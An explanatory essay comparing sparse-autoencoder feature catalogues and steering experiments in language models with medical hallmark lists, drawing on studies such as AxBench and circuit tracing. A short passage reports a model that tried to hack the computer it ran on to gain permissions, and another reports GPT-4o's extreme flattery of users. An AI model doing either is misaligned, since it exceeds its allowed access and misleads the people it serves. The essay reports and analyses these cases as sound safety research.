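A hallmark usually names one part of such a chain, and finding a target within that part can take years. Scientists had seen by 1945 that tumours make new blood vessels grow, a process called angiogenesis, and in 1971 the surgeon Judah Folkman proposed treating cancer by preventing it. But drug companies still had no specific molecule to target. Biochemists purified the target, VEGF, 12 years later, in 1983, and others cloned its gene in 1989. Researchers could then make an antibody against VEGF and test whether tumours shrank.

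Researchers could measure the difference by adapting the survey by Minikel and colleagues. They would count a programme as supported if its target fits a hallmark, rather than if the target's gene is linked to the disease, and then calculate relative success as before. But almost every programme would probably qualify, as six of seven drugs did in the mouse tests of aging treatments, so the label could not separate successes from failures. Genetic support can help distinguish them because few programmes have it and it concerns what happens in people when one particular gene is more or less active.

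Causal evidence about a single target doesn't guarantee that a compound acts on that target, as the case of OTS964 showed, or that a change late in life will have as large an effect as one present from birth. But researchers can settle these specific doubts by removing the target from a cell or running a trial. If they know only that a process contributes to a disease, they still have to identify a target before they can test it this way.

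## Whether catalogues of network features share the weaknesses of the medical lists

A catalogue of network features seems to avoid the long search that medicine faces between identifying a process and finding a treatment target, because a researcher can act on any entry directly. But the entries may still be the wrong ones. Critics of the hallmarks lists found arbitrary entries, missing entries, correlates that look like causes, and connected processes that look separate. Researchers have looked for all four problems in networks.

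### Catalogues that change from run to run

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. If a model had a single true set of features, and training reliably found it, the seed would make no difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same model and the same text, in the same order, changing only the seed.

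The features come out in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match the features in one catalogue to those in the other. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two directions at right angles, and paired the features with an algorithm that maximized the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Such pairs are much more similar than two random directions would be, since random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle.

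Two catalogues of about 33,000 features each for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Two catalogues of 131,000 features each for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose also trained nine catalogues for Pythia, and about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. The closest match in the other catalogue responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. An engineer with only that other catalogue might have found no feature to act on for country names in citations.

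A larger experiment found more overlap between catalogues. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Each autoencoder's catalogue had only 16,384 entries, which may partly explain the greater overlap, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger catalogues overlap less.

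Removing stable features also did far more damage than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. They measured how much worse the autoencoder reconstructed the network's activity and how much worse the model predicted the next word. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable features.

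Taken together, the unstable features covered nearly the same region of the network's activity in each run but divided it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but features from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

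The number of entries in a catalogue also affects which features it lists. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A catalogue with six entries can list each colour and each shape, and so describe a blue square with two entries. With nine entries, it can list every combination and describe a blue square with one. Training penalises using many entries at once, which favours "blue square" over the simpler "blue" and "square".

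Something similar happens in real catalogues. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the entries of a catalogue for GPT-2 to see whether the entries would break down further. The entry for Albert Einstein split into components that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

The size of the catalogue directly affects treatment. To stop a model responding to the colour blue, an engineer would suppress one feature using the six-entry catalogue, but would have to find and suppress three using the nine-entry one. If the engineer missed the feature for blue triangles, the model would still respond to them. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several catalogue sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

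The choice of entries is therefore partly arbitrary, as it is for the medical lists. But researchers can measure and reduce the arbitrariness of a catalogue because they can build it many times independently, which nobody can do for a list like the hallmarks of aging. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those most likely to recur, and built a more stable catalogue that described the network's activity about as well as before.

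### What the catalogues leave out

Leask and colleagues also tested whether small catalogues miss things. They added features from a larger catalogue to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, that meant the smaller one had lacked that information. In a GPT-2 catalogue of 1,536 entries, 657 features had no close counterpart in a catalogue of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure".

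Larger catalogues leave things out as well. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, the autoencoders accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's activity. Researchers sometimes call the unexplained remainder "dark matter". One participant in *SAE vs. RepE*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, listed possible remedies for several faults of sparse autoencoders but knew of none for this one. The missing 11% could be mostly noise, or it could include something rare and dangerous, so its size doesn't show how much it matters.

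No one has a complete list of a real model's features to check a catalogue against, so researchers also use artificial data with known features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test with 128 such features. An autoencoder that used 20 catalogue entries at a time recovered 98.4% of them, while the same type of autoencoder with 50 entries at a time recovered 23.4%. With a real model, nobody would know which setting was right. A researcher who judged by reconstruction accuracy alone could choose the wrong one, because in GPT-2 allowing more entries makes the reconstruction more accurate.

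The most ambitious attempt at completeness is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers tried to trace how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a particular prompt to its answer. They replaced part of the network with a substitute that is easier to interpret, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The substitute had 30 million features, and the researchers could then diagram which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

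The substitute does not behave exactly like the original, so each diagram includes "error nodes" that make up the difference and that nobody can interpret. The method also uses the network's attention layers, which move information between words, without explaining them.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from these successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model was doing. The figure is an informal estimate for one model in early 2025, so it can't be used as a success rate for the field. It led them to warn that a safety check using the method is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong with a model, even if it finds no problems.

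### Labels and effects

Labels usually come from the texts that activate a feature, so they describe what accompanies the feature, not how it affects the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues class a label based on a few selected examples as weak evidence even about what the feature responds to.

*The Story So Far*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a case in which feature labels suggested the wrong treatment. Anthropic was studying episodes in which a newer model, Claude Mythos, took overly aggressive actions, such as trying to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these episodes, but suppressing them made the model more aggressive. The features had apparently been part of the computation that detected risky actions and restrained the model.

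The label was right about the subject and useless for predicting the direction of the effect, as "cellular senescence" can be.

Changing a feature and watching the output is a much better test. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Before intervening, they identified and labelled groups of features for Dallas, Texas and naming a capital. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had merely accompanied the answer, replacing them should not have changed it to California's capital.

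The experiment needed unusual multipliers, though. A participant in *SAE vs. RepE* noticed that in the version that replaced Texas with China, the researchers multiplied the China features by 8 and the Texas features by −2. If the features had represented the two places cleanly, setting the Texas features to zero should have been enough.

An intervention can also work by a different route than the one its designers assumed. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a direction with two components, one that tracks a concept without influencing the output and one that can influence the output but is normally inactive. Changing the network's activity along the combined direction alters the answer, but through a route that the model was not using before. The cancer drug OTS964 likewise worked by a route that its developers had not intended. The route may not matter to an engineer who only wants a different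 answer, but the edit is then weak evidence of how the model normally works, so it gives less reason to expect the same result on new prompts.

Checking the effects of features seems to help in practice. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using posts that people had tagged by topic, then kept only the features that scored well on a test of their influence on the output. They found that these steered a model much better than features with automatic labels.

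### Features that overlap and interact

Although a catalogue lists each feature on its own line, an engineer cannot adjust one and leave all the others unchanged, because there are too many features for all of them to be at right angles to one another. Suppose two features have a cosine similarity of 0.2. Adding 10 units of the first also adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 units in the direction of the second. One such disturbance may be harmless, but a strong push on a single feature slightly disturbs many others at once.

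Features also affect one another through the network's later computations. Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways operating in parallel on almost every prompt. For example, the model had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin as well as the route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. If a researcher blocks one route, the other may still produce the answer. Later parts of a network can also compensate in other ways.

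A single feature can also have several uses. One of the Texas features responded mainly to texts about law and government in Texas, topics that had little to do with the question about the capital. An engineer who suppressed the feature to change the answer to that question might also affect the model's answers about Texan law.

The diagrams don't always predict which features matter most. Anthropic trained one model to put chocolate into recipes, even where it made no sense, and the model's answer for the best soup ingredient was chocolate. In the diagram, the features that represented this kind of trained bias contributed only weakly, and features for ordinary cooking contributed more. Yet suppressing the bias features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

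Some mechanisms do have clearly separate parts. When the model adds two numbers, one circuit computes the last digit of the result and another computes its approximate size. An engineer might well be able to repair one circuit without harming the other.

The diagrams also estimate how strongly each part affects the others, and in what direction, but only for one prompt at a time. Austad and colleagues found such estimates missing from the aging list.

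### The microprocessor experiment

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from the abilities a patient or animal loses when that part is damaged. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this reasoning and several other neuroscience methods on a microprocessor whose workings were already known.

They chose the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors that ran early Apple computers and the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor at every moment. "Unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level," Jonas said in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

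Jonas and Kording disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling some transistors stopped all three games, while disabling others made no difference. A smaller group was essential to just one game, so a researcher who didn't know the chip might have concluded that it had "Donkey Kong transistors".

The chip's transistors carry out small, general operations, such as adding two digits, so none of them is specific to Donkey Kong. A game fails if it needs an operation that no longer works. The experiment correctly showed that Donkey Kong does not start without a particular transistor, but it would be a mistake to name that transistor after Donkey Kong just because it was the only one of the three games affected by the transistor's loss.

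The same could happen with a feature in a language model. Suppose removing it stops the model from giving a certain kind of false answer. The feature may be specific to false answers, or it may do something general that many honest answers also need. Researchers can tell which is true only by testing on many other tasks.

A 2002 essay by Lazebnik, the critic of the cancer list, inspired the study. He imagined biologists trying to repair a radio by removing parts from working radios and naming each part after what went wrong. They would have a long catalogue of parts but couldn't fix a radio whose parts were all intact but out of tune.

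### Organisms and networks compared

Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip, and the standard methods still gave misleading results, so access is not enough for understanding. It does make mistakes much easier to find, and researchers have far more access to networks than to patients or mice.

| | Organism | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Evolution, without a designer | Training, without anyone planning the mechanisms |
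| Parts | Interact, and can often replace one another | Interact, and can often replace one another |
| What researchers can observe | Samples of some tissues at some times | Every stored number and all internal activity |
| Copies | No two individuals are exactly alike | Exact copies at almost no cost |
| Undoing an intervention | Often impossible | Always possible |
| Time for an experiment | Three to four years for a mouse lifespan study | Seconds to hours |
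| How long a discovery stays useful | Decades | Perhaps only until the next model |
| Measure of success | Survival, and established measures of health | None that everyone accepts |

Clinical trials need many patients because the people who take a drug differ in many ways from those who take the placebo. A researcher studying a network can run it twice on the same prompt and change one feature in only one run, so the other run serves as an exact control. If the researcher also fixes any random choices in how the model picks its words, the change must account for the whole difference between the runs. This shows what the change did on that prompt, but not what it will do on others.

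Researchers can also find out that an idea about a network is wrong on the same day they form it. Lindsey and colleagues report that when circuit tracing works, a practised researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within two hours, although checking it takes longer.

Researchers can test their methods on a network that has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 filled with random numbers. Few of the features recurred from run to run, but many of the automatic descriptions still scored well, so a convincing label is poor evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. Medicine has no equivalent check, because every organism that researchers can study has real mechanisms to find.

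Medicine has two advantages. First, human biology barely changes from one generation to the next, so a drug that blocks BCR-ABL still works on patients who develop leukaemia today. Companies, by contrast, replace their language models every few months. Lindsey and colleagues published their study of a model from October 2024 in March 2025, and a catalogue made for that model does not fit its successors. Some features probably have counterparts in other models, and the methods carry over, but researchers have to find and test the targets again.

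Medicine also has better measures of success. Doctors can count deaths, and they mostly agree on what a healthy heart does. People disagree about whether a language model is working properly when it declines a borderline request. Even a simple property can be good or bad depending on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of features that represent a text's language. One group strengthened this information to make a model answer in a chosen language. Another removed it because it interfered with searching for documents with the same meaning in different languages. Without an agreed measure, two teams can carefully test the same intervention and disagree about whether it helped.

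### Whether networks are too complex to explain

Some critics think better catalogues would not solve the problem. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which vast numbers of weak connections produce behaviour that none of the parts has by itself. On this view, nobody should expect to explain a language model feature by feature, just as meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule of air.

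They also argue that any short explanation of an advanced model must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The model's stored numbers fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's record. Saliency maps, an earlier method, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its decision, but a 2020 study found that some barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers. A 2023 project on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, took months to find components involved in one task, and these performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

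Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". He argues that they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and that biologists have not given up. But the 6502 chip was also closed, deterministic and designed by people, and the methods of neuroscience still failed on it. People also designed only the general structure of a language model and its training, not the mechanisms that training produced.

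The chip is also a difficult example for Hendrycks and Hiscott. Engineers understand it completely, despite its thousands of interacting parts, because they describe it in terms of adders and memory registers instead of single transistors. So complexity alone does not rule out a mechanistic explanation if someone can find the right units. Nobody designed language models to have such units, so it is unclear whether they have any that work as well. The instability of the feature catalogues suggests that sparse autoencoders have not found any yet.

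The argument about size is convincing only for some purposes. A company that wants to certify that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour needs a nearly complete explanation of the model, and Lindsey and colleagues accept that their method is not ready for this. Repairing a model may require much less, just as the developers of PCSK9 inhibitors did not need a full account of heart disease.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers choose a concept such as honesty, find the pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with it, and strengthen or weaken that pattern. Hendrycks helped develop the approach, so he has a stake in the comparison. Representation engineering and feature catalogues are more alike than the dispute suggests, because in both cases the researcher ends up changing the network's activity along some direction. They differ in whether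 the researcher starts with a concept or a catalogue. The person who started the *SAE vs. RepE* discussion saw no reason why the two could not coexist.

Starting with a concept works only if somebody has thought of it. The best argument for a catalogue is that it can reveal features nobody thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to improvise its rhymes, choosing a word only when it reached the end of a line. Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the line began, and when they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". A researcher who shared their expectation would have had little reason to look for planning before the line began.

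Some interpretability researchers have lowered their aims. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to hope for a complete account of how a model works. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that safety will need a portfolio of methods, and that he has become "a big convert" to probes, which are simple and not meant to explain a model fully. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises the new aim as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. That might be enough to find something to repair, but it does not resolve the worry about unusual cases. Nanda seems to accept this, since he wants other methods to fill the gaps.

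On safety, Potts concedes most of what the critics say about results so far, and writes that he still has no success story to cite. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, the company fixed it by changing the training and the instructions, and analysis of features or circuits played no part.

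### What to expect from steering and repair

If feature catalogues share the weaknesses of the medical lists but are much easier to test, several predictions should follow, and experiments could refute any of them.

1. Features that researchers choose for their measured effect on the output should steer better than features they choose by label. Some of the features with promising labels should push the model in the wrong direction.
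2. Removing one feature should often leave a behaviour in place, because the catalogue has split the concept among several entries or the model has another route to the same answer. Acting on a group of features should work better.
3. Stronger steering should do more damage to unrelated abilities, because the features overlap. A test on a handful of prompts will usually miss this.
4. When engineers already know which behaviour they want and have examples of it, methods that need no catalogue should do about as well or better. The catalogue should be most useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to look for.
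5. Repairs should last best where a behaviour depends almost entirely on one mechanism, as early chronic myeloid leukaemia depends on BCR-ABL. A single stored fact is a more promising candidate than a broad trait such as honesty, which probably draws on many parts of the network.

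## Steering experiments with catalogued features

The quickest way to test most of these predictions is to steer the model with a feature and compare its answer with the one a simpler method produces. Researchers ran many such comparisons in 2025 and 2026, often on Google's Gemma 2 models, because anyone can download catalogues of their features.

### How an engineer pushes on a feature

At each layer of its computation, a language model holds its internal activity as a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder turns x into a list of feature strengths, a, and then turns a back into an approximation of x:

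encoder: a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training sets the numbers in W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec. The function σ sets weak values to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, d. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by that feature's strength and adds the results.

To steer the model, an engineer picks a feature i and a strength α, and adds that much of the feature's direction to the activity:

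x′ = x + α dᵢ

The model continues its computation from x′ instead of x, and the engineer usually repeats the push for every word.

Some researchers instead hold the feature at a fixed strength, c. They replace aᵢ with c and run the decoder. The result is missing whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, so Jørgensen and Hansen add the missing part, x − x̂, back in. Everything then cancels except one term:

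x′ = x + (c − aᵢ) dᵢ

This also pushes the activity along the feature's direction, but the size of the push depends on how active the feature already was. Leaving out the correction can do harm by itself. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that an image classifier's accuracy on one set of pictures fell from 57% to below 40% when the classifier ran on the autoencoder's approximation instead of the original activity.

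Because features overlap, pushing one also moves others. A small example shows by how much, and how an engineer could avoid it. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, x = (2, 3). Feature A, politeness, has the direction (1, 0), and feature B, agreeing with the user, has the direction (0.28, 0.96). Both directions have length 1, and their overlap, measured by cosine similarity, is 0.28. This is realistic, since *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) reports average overlaps of 0.18 to 0.39 between features and their closest neighbours in four catalogues.

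We can find how much of the activity lies along a direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For B this gives 2 × 0.28 + 3 × 0.96 = 3.44. The engineer adds 10 units of politeness, so x′ = (12, 3).

| Activity along the direction | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (politeness) | 2 | 12 | +10 |
| B (agreeing with the user) | 3.44 | 6.24 | +2.8 |

The engineer wanted a more polite model but also nearly doubled the activity of B, the feature for agreeing with the user. Someone who knew about B could leave it unchanged by pushing along (0.92, −0.27) instead, the part of the politeness feature A at right angles to B. But a real catalogue has so many overlapping features that any push will change at least one other feature.

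### From the Golden Gate Bridge to AxBench

In May 2024 Anthropic published a catalogue of millions of features for its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held that feature's activation at many times its normal maximum, the model brought the bridge into answers on almost any subject and described itself as the bridge. The company let the public talk to this version for a day, and it became the best-known example of feature steering.

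The demonstration proved that the catalogue contained at least one direction with a strong and recognisable effect. It could not show how often steering works, or whether it works better than telling the model to talk about the bridge. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AXBENCH*, to test both. Potts, one of those colleagues, defends interpretability research against its critics in other work.

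The task is to make a model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. Wu and colleagues used the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, with 500 concepts for each layer they tested. They took the concepts from the automatic labels in the models' feature catalogues, so every concept came with a feature that was supposed to represent it.

Another language model then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, and it is zero if any of them is zero.

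Two answers that Jørgensen and Hansen later published illustrate the scoring. When a user asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered with an alcohol feature replied "Bonsoir" and then advised drinking responsibly. The answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for following the request and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. When another user asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered with a China feature described the sights of Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for following the request, so its overall score was 0.

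Steering strength works much like the dose of a drug. Steering too weakly changes nothing, and Wu and colleagues found that the model followed requests less well as they increased the strength. For each concept, they therefore chose the strength that scored best on some of the requests and measured the score on the others. The table gives average scores for two layers of the larger model.

| Method | What it needs besides the concept's name | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
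|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Nothing | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | Labelled examples | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Labelled examples | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| One trained direction (ReFT-r1) | Labelled examples | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference of means | Labelled examples | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Feature chosen by its automatic label | A catalogue | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | A catalogue and labelled examples | 0.19 | 0.14 |

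In the prompting condition, a second language model wrote an instruction for Gemma to include the concept. The fine-tuning methods train a small number of extra parameters on examples. A difference of means, the simplest direction to compute from labelled texts, is the average activity on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't.

The catalogue's features performed poorly at steering, even though the test favoured them in one respect by drawing every concept from the catalogue's own labels. Prompting scored more than five times as high, and the difference of means also scored higher. Using labelled examples to choose the features did not help, but this method selected the feature that best detected each concept in a text, which may do little to make the model produce that concept.

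### Features that respond and features that act

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that Wu and colleagues steered with the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to something in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes next.

To tell them apart, Arad and colleagues first work out which 20 words a feature's direction favours, by applying the model's own final step (the one that turns activity into a score for every word) to the direction alone. The input score is the share of the words that most strongly activate the feature that also appear on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and push hard on the feature. They then take the listed word that now ranks highest among the model's predictions:

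output score ≈ (1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size) × probability of that word

A score near 1 means the push makes the model almost certain to write one of the feature's own words. The calculation also subtracts the same quantity measured without the push, but this is close to zero after a neutral opening. The test takes one run of the model per feature and needs no labelled examples.

Arad and colleagues tested a feature in Gemma 2 that responded to the word "primary". It had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately produced nothing they counted as steering, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at a higher strength it wrote only "hair hair hair".

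Few features score highly on both measures. Input features are mostly in the early layers and output features in the late ones, which makes sense because a network has to process text before it can continue it. Steering with features that score highly on both can have odd effects. For example, steering with one for "contact" made the model write about lenses.

Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench test with the same pairs of concepts and features, but kept only the features with an output score of at least 0.1.

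| Features on AxBench, larger model | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from Wu and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Rerun by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Rerun, output score of 0.1 or more | 0.55 | 0.47 |

They report a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares their filtered scores with those of Wu and colleagues. Their unfiltered rerun already scored higher than Wu and colleagues' original, perhaps because they sampled different requests or because the judge is unstable. Compared with that rerun, the filter improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31.

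The filtered averages also cover fewer concepts, while the scores for other methods cover all of them. They resemble a cancer drug's response rate among patients selected by a genetic test, which is higher than the rate among all patients because it excludes those who weren't selected. An engineer still can't steer toward a concept whose feature fails the filter.

The filter provides information that the label lacks. In a separate test on features from every layer, dropping those with low output scores roughly doubled the number of intended words in the steered text, while dropping the same number of features at random made no difference. This test is slightly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both count words from the same list. However, the filter also improved results in the AxBench rerun, which used an independent judge.

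### What changed in the 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen's paper has a bolder title, which ends with the claim that sparse autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines". Instead of automatic labels, they used tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They checked how well each feature's activity in a post predicted each tag. They removed features with very low output scores and kept the 50 best matches.

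| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Automatic labels from the catalogue | The same, minus those whose feature failed the filter | Tags that people gave to forum posts |
| Choice of feature | The one with that label | The one with that label, if its output score was high enough | The best match between a feature and a tag |
| Labelled examples needed | No | No | Yes, but existing tags were enough |
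| Layers of the larger model | 20 and 31 | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Outcome | Below the difference of means | Above the published score for the difference of means | Close to the published LoRA scores for several forums |

They also tested 20 strengths for each feature, from 100 to 575. They contrast this with Wu and colleagues' AxBench, which they say used one strength for all features, but the AxBench paper describes choosing a strength for each concept.

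Jørgensen and Hansen tested what caused the improvement and found that it came mainly from which features they picked and how they labelled them. The features they picked steered better than random ones even under the old automatic labels. The way they edited the activity cannot explain the improvement, because steering with 100 random features, judged by their automatic labels, gave scores about as low as those of Wu and colleagues. Using catalogues with fewer active features made little difference, and the output score helped only modestly.

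Here, a feature that matched a human tag well usually also produced the topic, which is in tension with the idea that engineers must measure a feature's effect before trusting it. Jørgensen and Hansen call this surprising, since a correlation need not be causal. One explanation is that the automatic labels were poor. Another is that well-matched features for popular topics are the easy cases, and that measuring the effect matters more for other features.

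Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on their own topics, but used its published scores on the AxBench concepts. This weakens the comparison, because their topics were probably easier. Prompting also scored higher on them than on the AxBench concepts. Prompting still beat the features overall. The features scored nearly as well as prompting on the concept score alone, so they mostly lost points for fluency and for following requests. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "*controlled* damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. They could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same method.

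The scores may be a little too low, because the judge made mistakes. For example, a model steered with a Spain feature wrote a Spanish comment in its code, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept.

### Having a usable direction and knowing which one to use

These replies show that feature catalogues contain many usable directions. They are weaker evidence that someone with a particular problem could find the right one. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best matches and then measured how well those steered. An engineer who wants to stop a model from flattering its users needs a direction for flattery, and can't switch to one of the 50 concepts that work best.

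Chatzoudis and colleagues separate the two questions more clearly. They steered CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, to make it better at naming what a picture shows. Their first method strengthens every feature that is active in a picture and needs no labels. It raised accuracy on the CIFAR-100 picture set from 64.0% to 68.1%. Their second method looks up similar pictures and uses their correct labels to decide which features to strengthen and which to weaken. It reached 85.4%.

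Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that useful features exist but are hard to select. The features that best reconstruct a picture are not necessarily the ones that help to name it. However, some of the improvement occurs because the correct labels of similar pictures already reveal much of the answer. The labels used to select features can also be used to steer the original activity directly, without a catalogue. When the researchers did this, accuracy was 84.1%. On another set of pictures, Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy was 84.1% without the catalogue and 81.6% with it.

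If a catalogue splits one concept among several entries, steering with a group of them should work better than steering with one. The evidence for this is mixed at best. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking features by importance and steered with larger and larger groups from the top of each ranking. Steering did not improve steadily with group size under any of the rankings. Beyond a certain size, features with little or opposite effect began to outweigh the helpful ones. A well-chosen group may still work better than a single feature, but a high rank does not show that a feature will help.

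### Predicting side effects before steering

Doctors usually discover a drug's side effects by giving it to people. Duan asked whether measurements that require no steering are enough to estimate how cleanly a feature will steer a model.

The study covered 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan first pushed on every feature in a variety of texts and measured stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently the push changes the model's predictions across texts. It is 1 if the changes always point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that move by more than a small amount. Duan usually divides it by the size of the effect on the output, because otherwise a push could have low collateral just by having little effect.

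The predictors fall into four groups:

- the geometry of the catalogue, including how closely a feature's direction overlaps with its neighbours;
- how often the feature is active;
- which other features tend to be active with it;
- how strongly its direction affects the scores of possible next words.

Duan fitted a simple statistical model to four fifths of the features and used it to predict the rest, repeating this until every feature had a prediction. The correlations between predicted and actual rankings ranged from 0.40 to 0.59 for stability and from 0.38 to 0.63 for collateral, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Gemma had the lowest correlation for both. How often a feature was active was, by itself, a much weaker predictor.

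In a more practical test, Duan used the predictions to pick groups of 25 to 32 features expected to steer cleanly and groups of the same size expected not to. Duan then steered with both kinds of group in new texts.

| Model | Stability, clean v messy group | Collateral per unit of effect, clean v messy group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 v 0.54 | 3.49 v 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.88 v 0.80 | 0.68 v 0.71 (not significant) |
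| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 v 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 v 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 v 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 v 0.28 |

The features that Duan's method picked as clean did significantly better on both measures only in GPT-2 small. In Llama, they disturbed about a quarter fewer other features, which could be useful. But stability was only about 0.2 in both of the larger models, even for the clean features, so steering a feature in the same way had quite different effects in different texts.

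The method transfers between models better than the findings do. The best single predictor of collateral was overlap with neighbouring features in GPT-2 small, the effect on next-word scores in Pythia and Llama, and a property of the encoder in Gemma. For each new model, an engineer would therefore have to steer with a few hundred features and refit the predictor before using it to rank the others. When Duan replaced Llama's catalogue with one four times as large, the predictions still beat the simpler ones, but picking features by them became less reliable.

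Duan's pushes were also small, and doubling their strength in GPT-2 small weakened the advantage in collateral effects. Jørgensen and Hansen set their features to values in the hundreds, so these predictions may not hold for pushes strong enough to change the subject of an answer.

Even an accurate prediction of this kind gives only the amount of disturbance, not the type. Before the trastuzumab trials, a warning that the drug might harm the heart would have been much more useful than a warning that side effects were fairly likely. A safety engineer likewise needs to know whether steering will make the model worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with a crime. Changes in other catalogued features are only a rough guide to these effects, and they miss whatever the catalogue leaves out.

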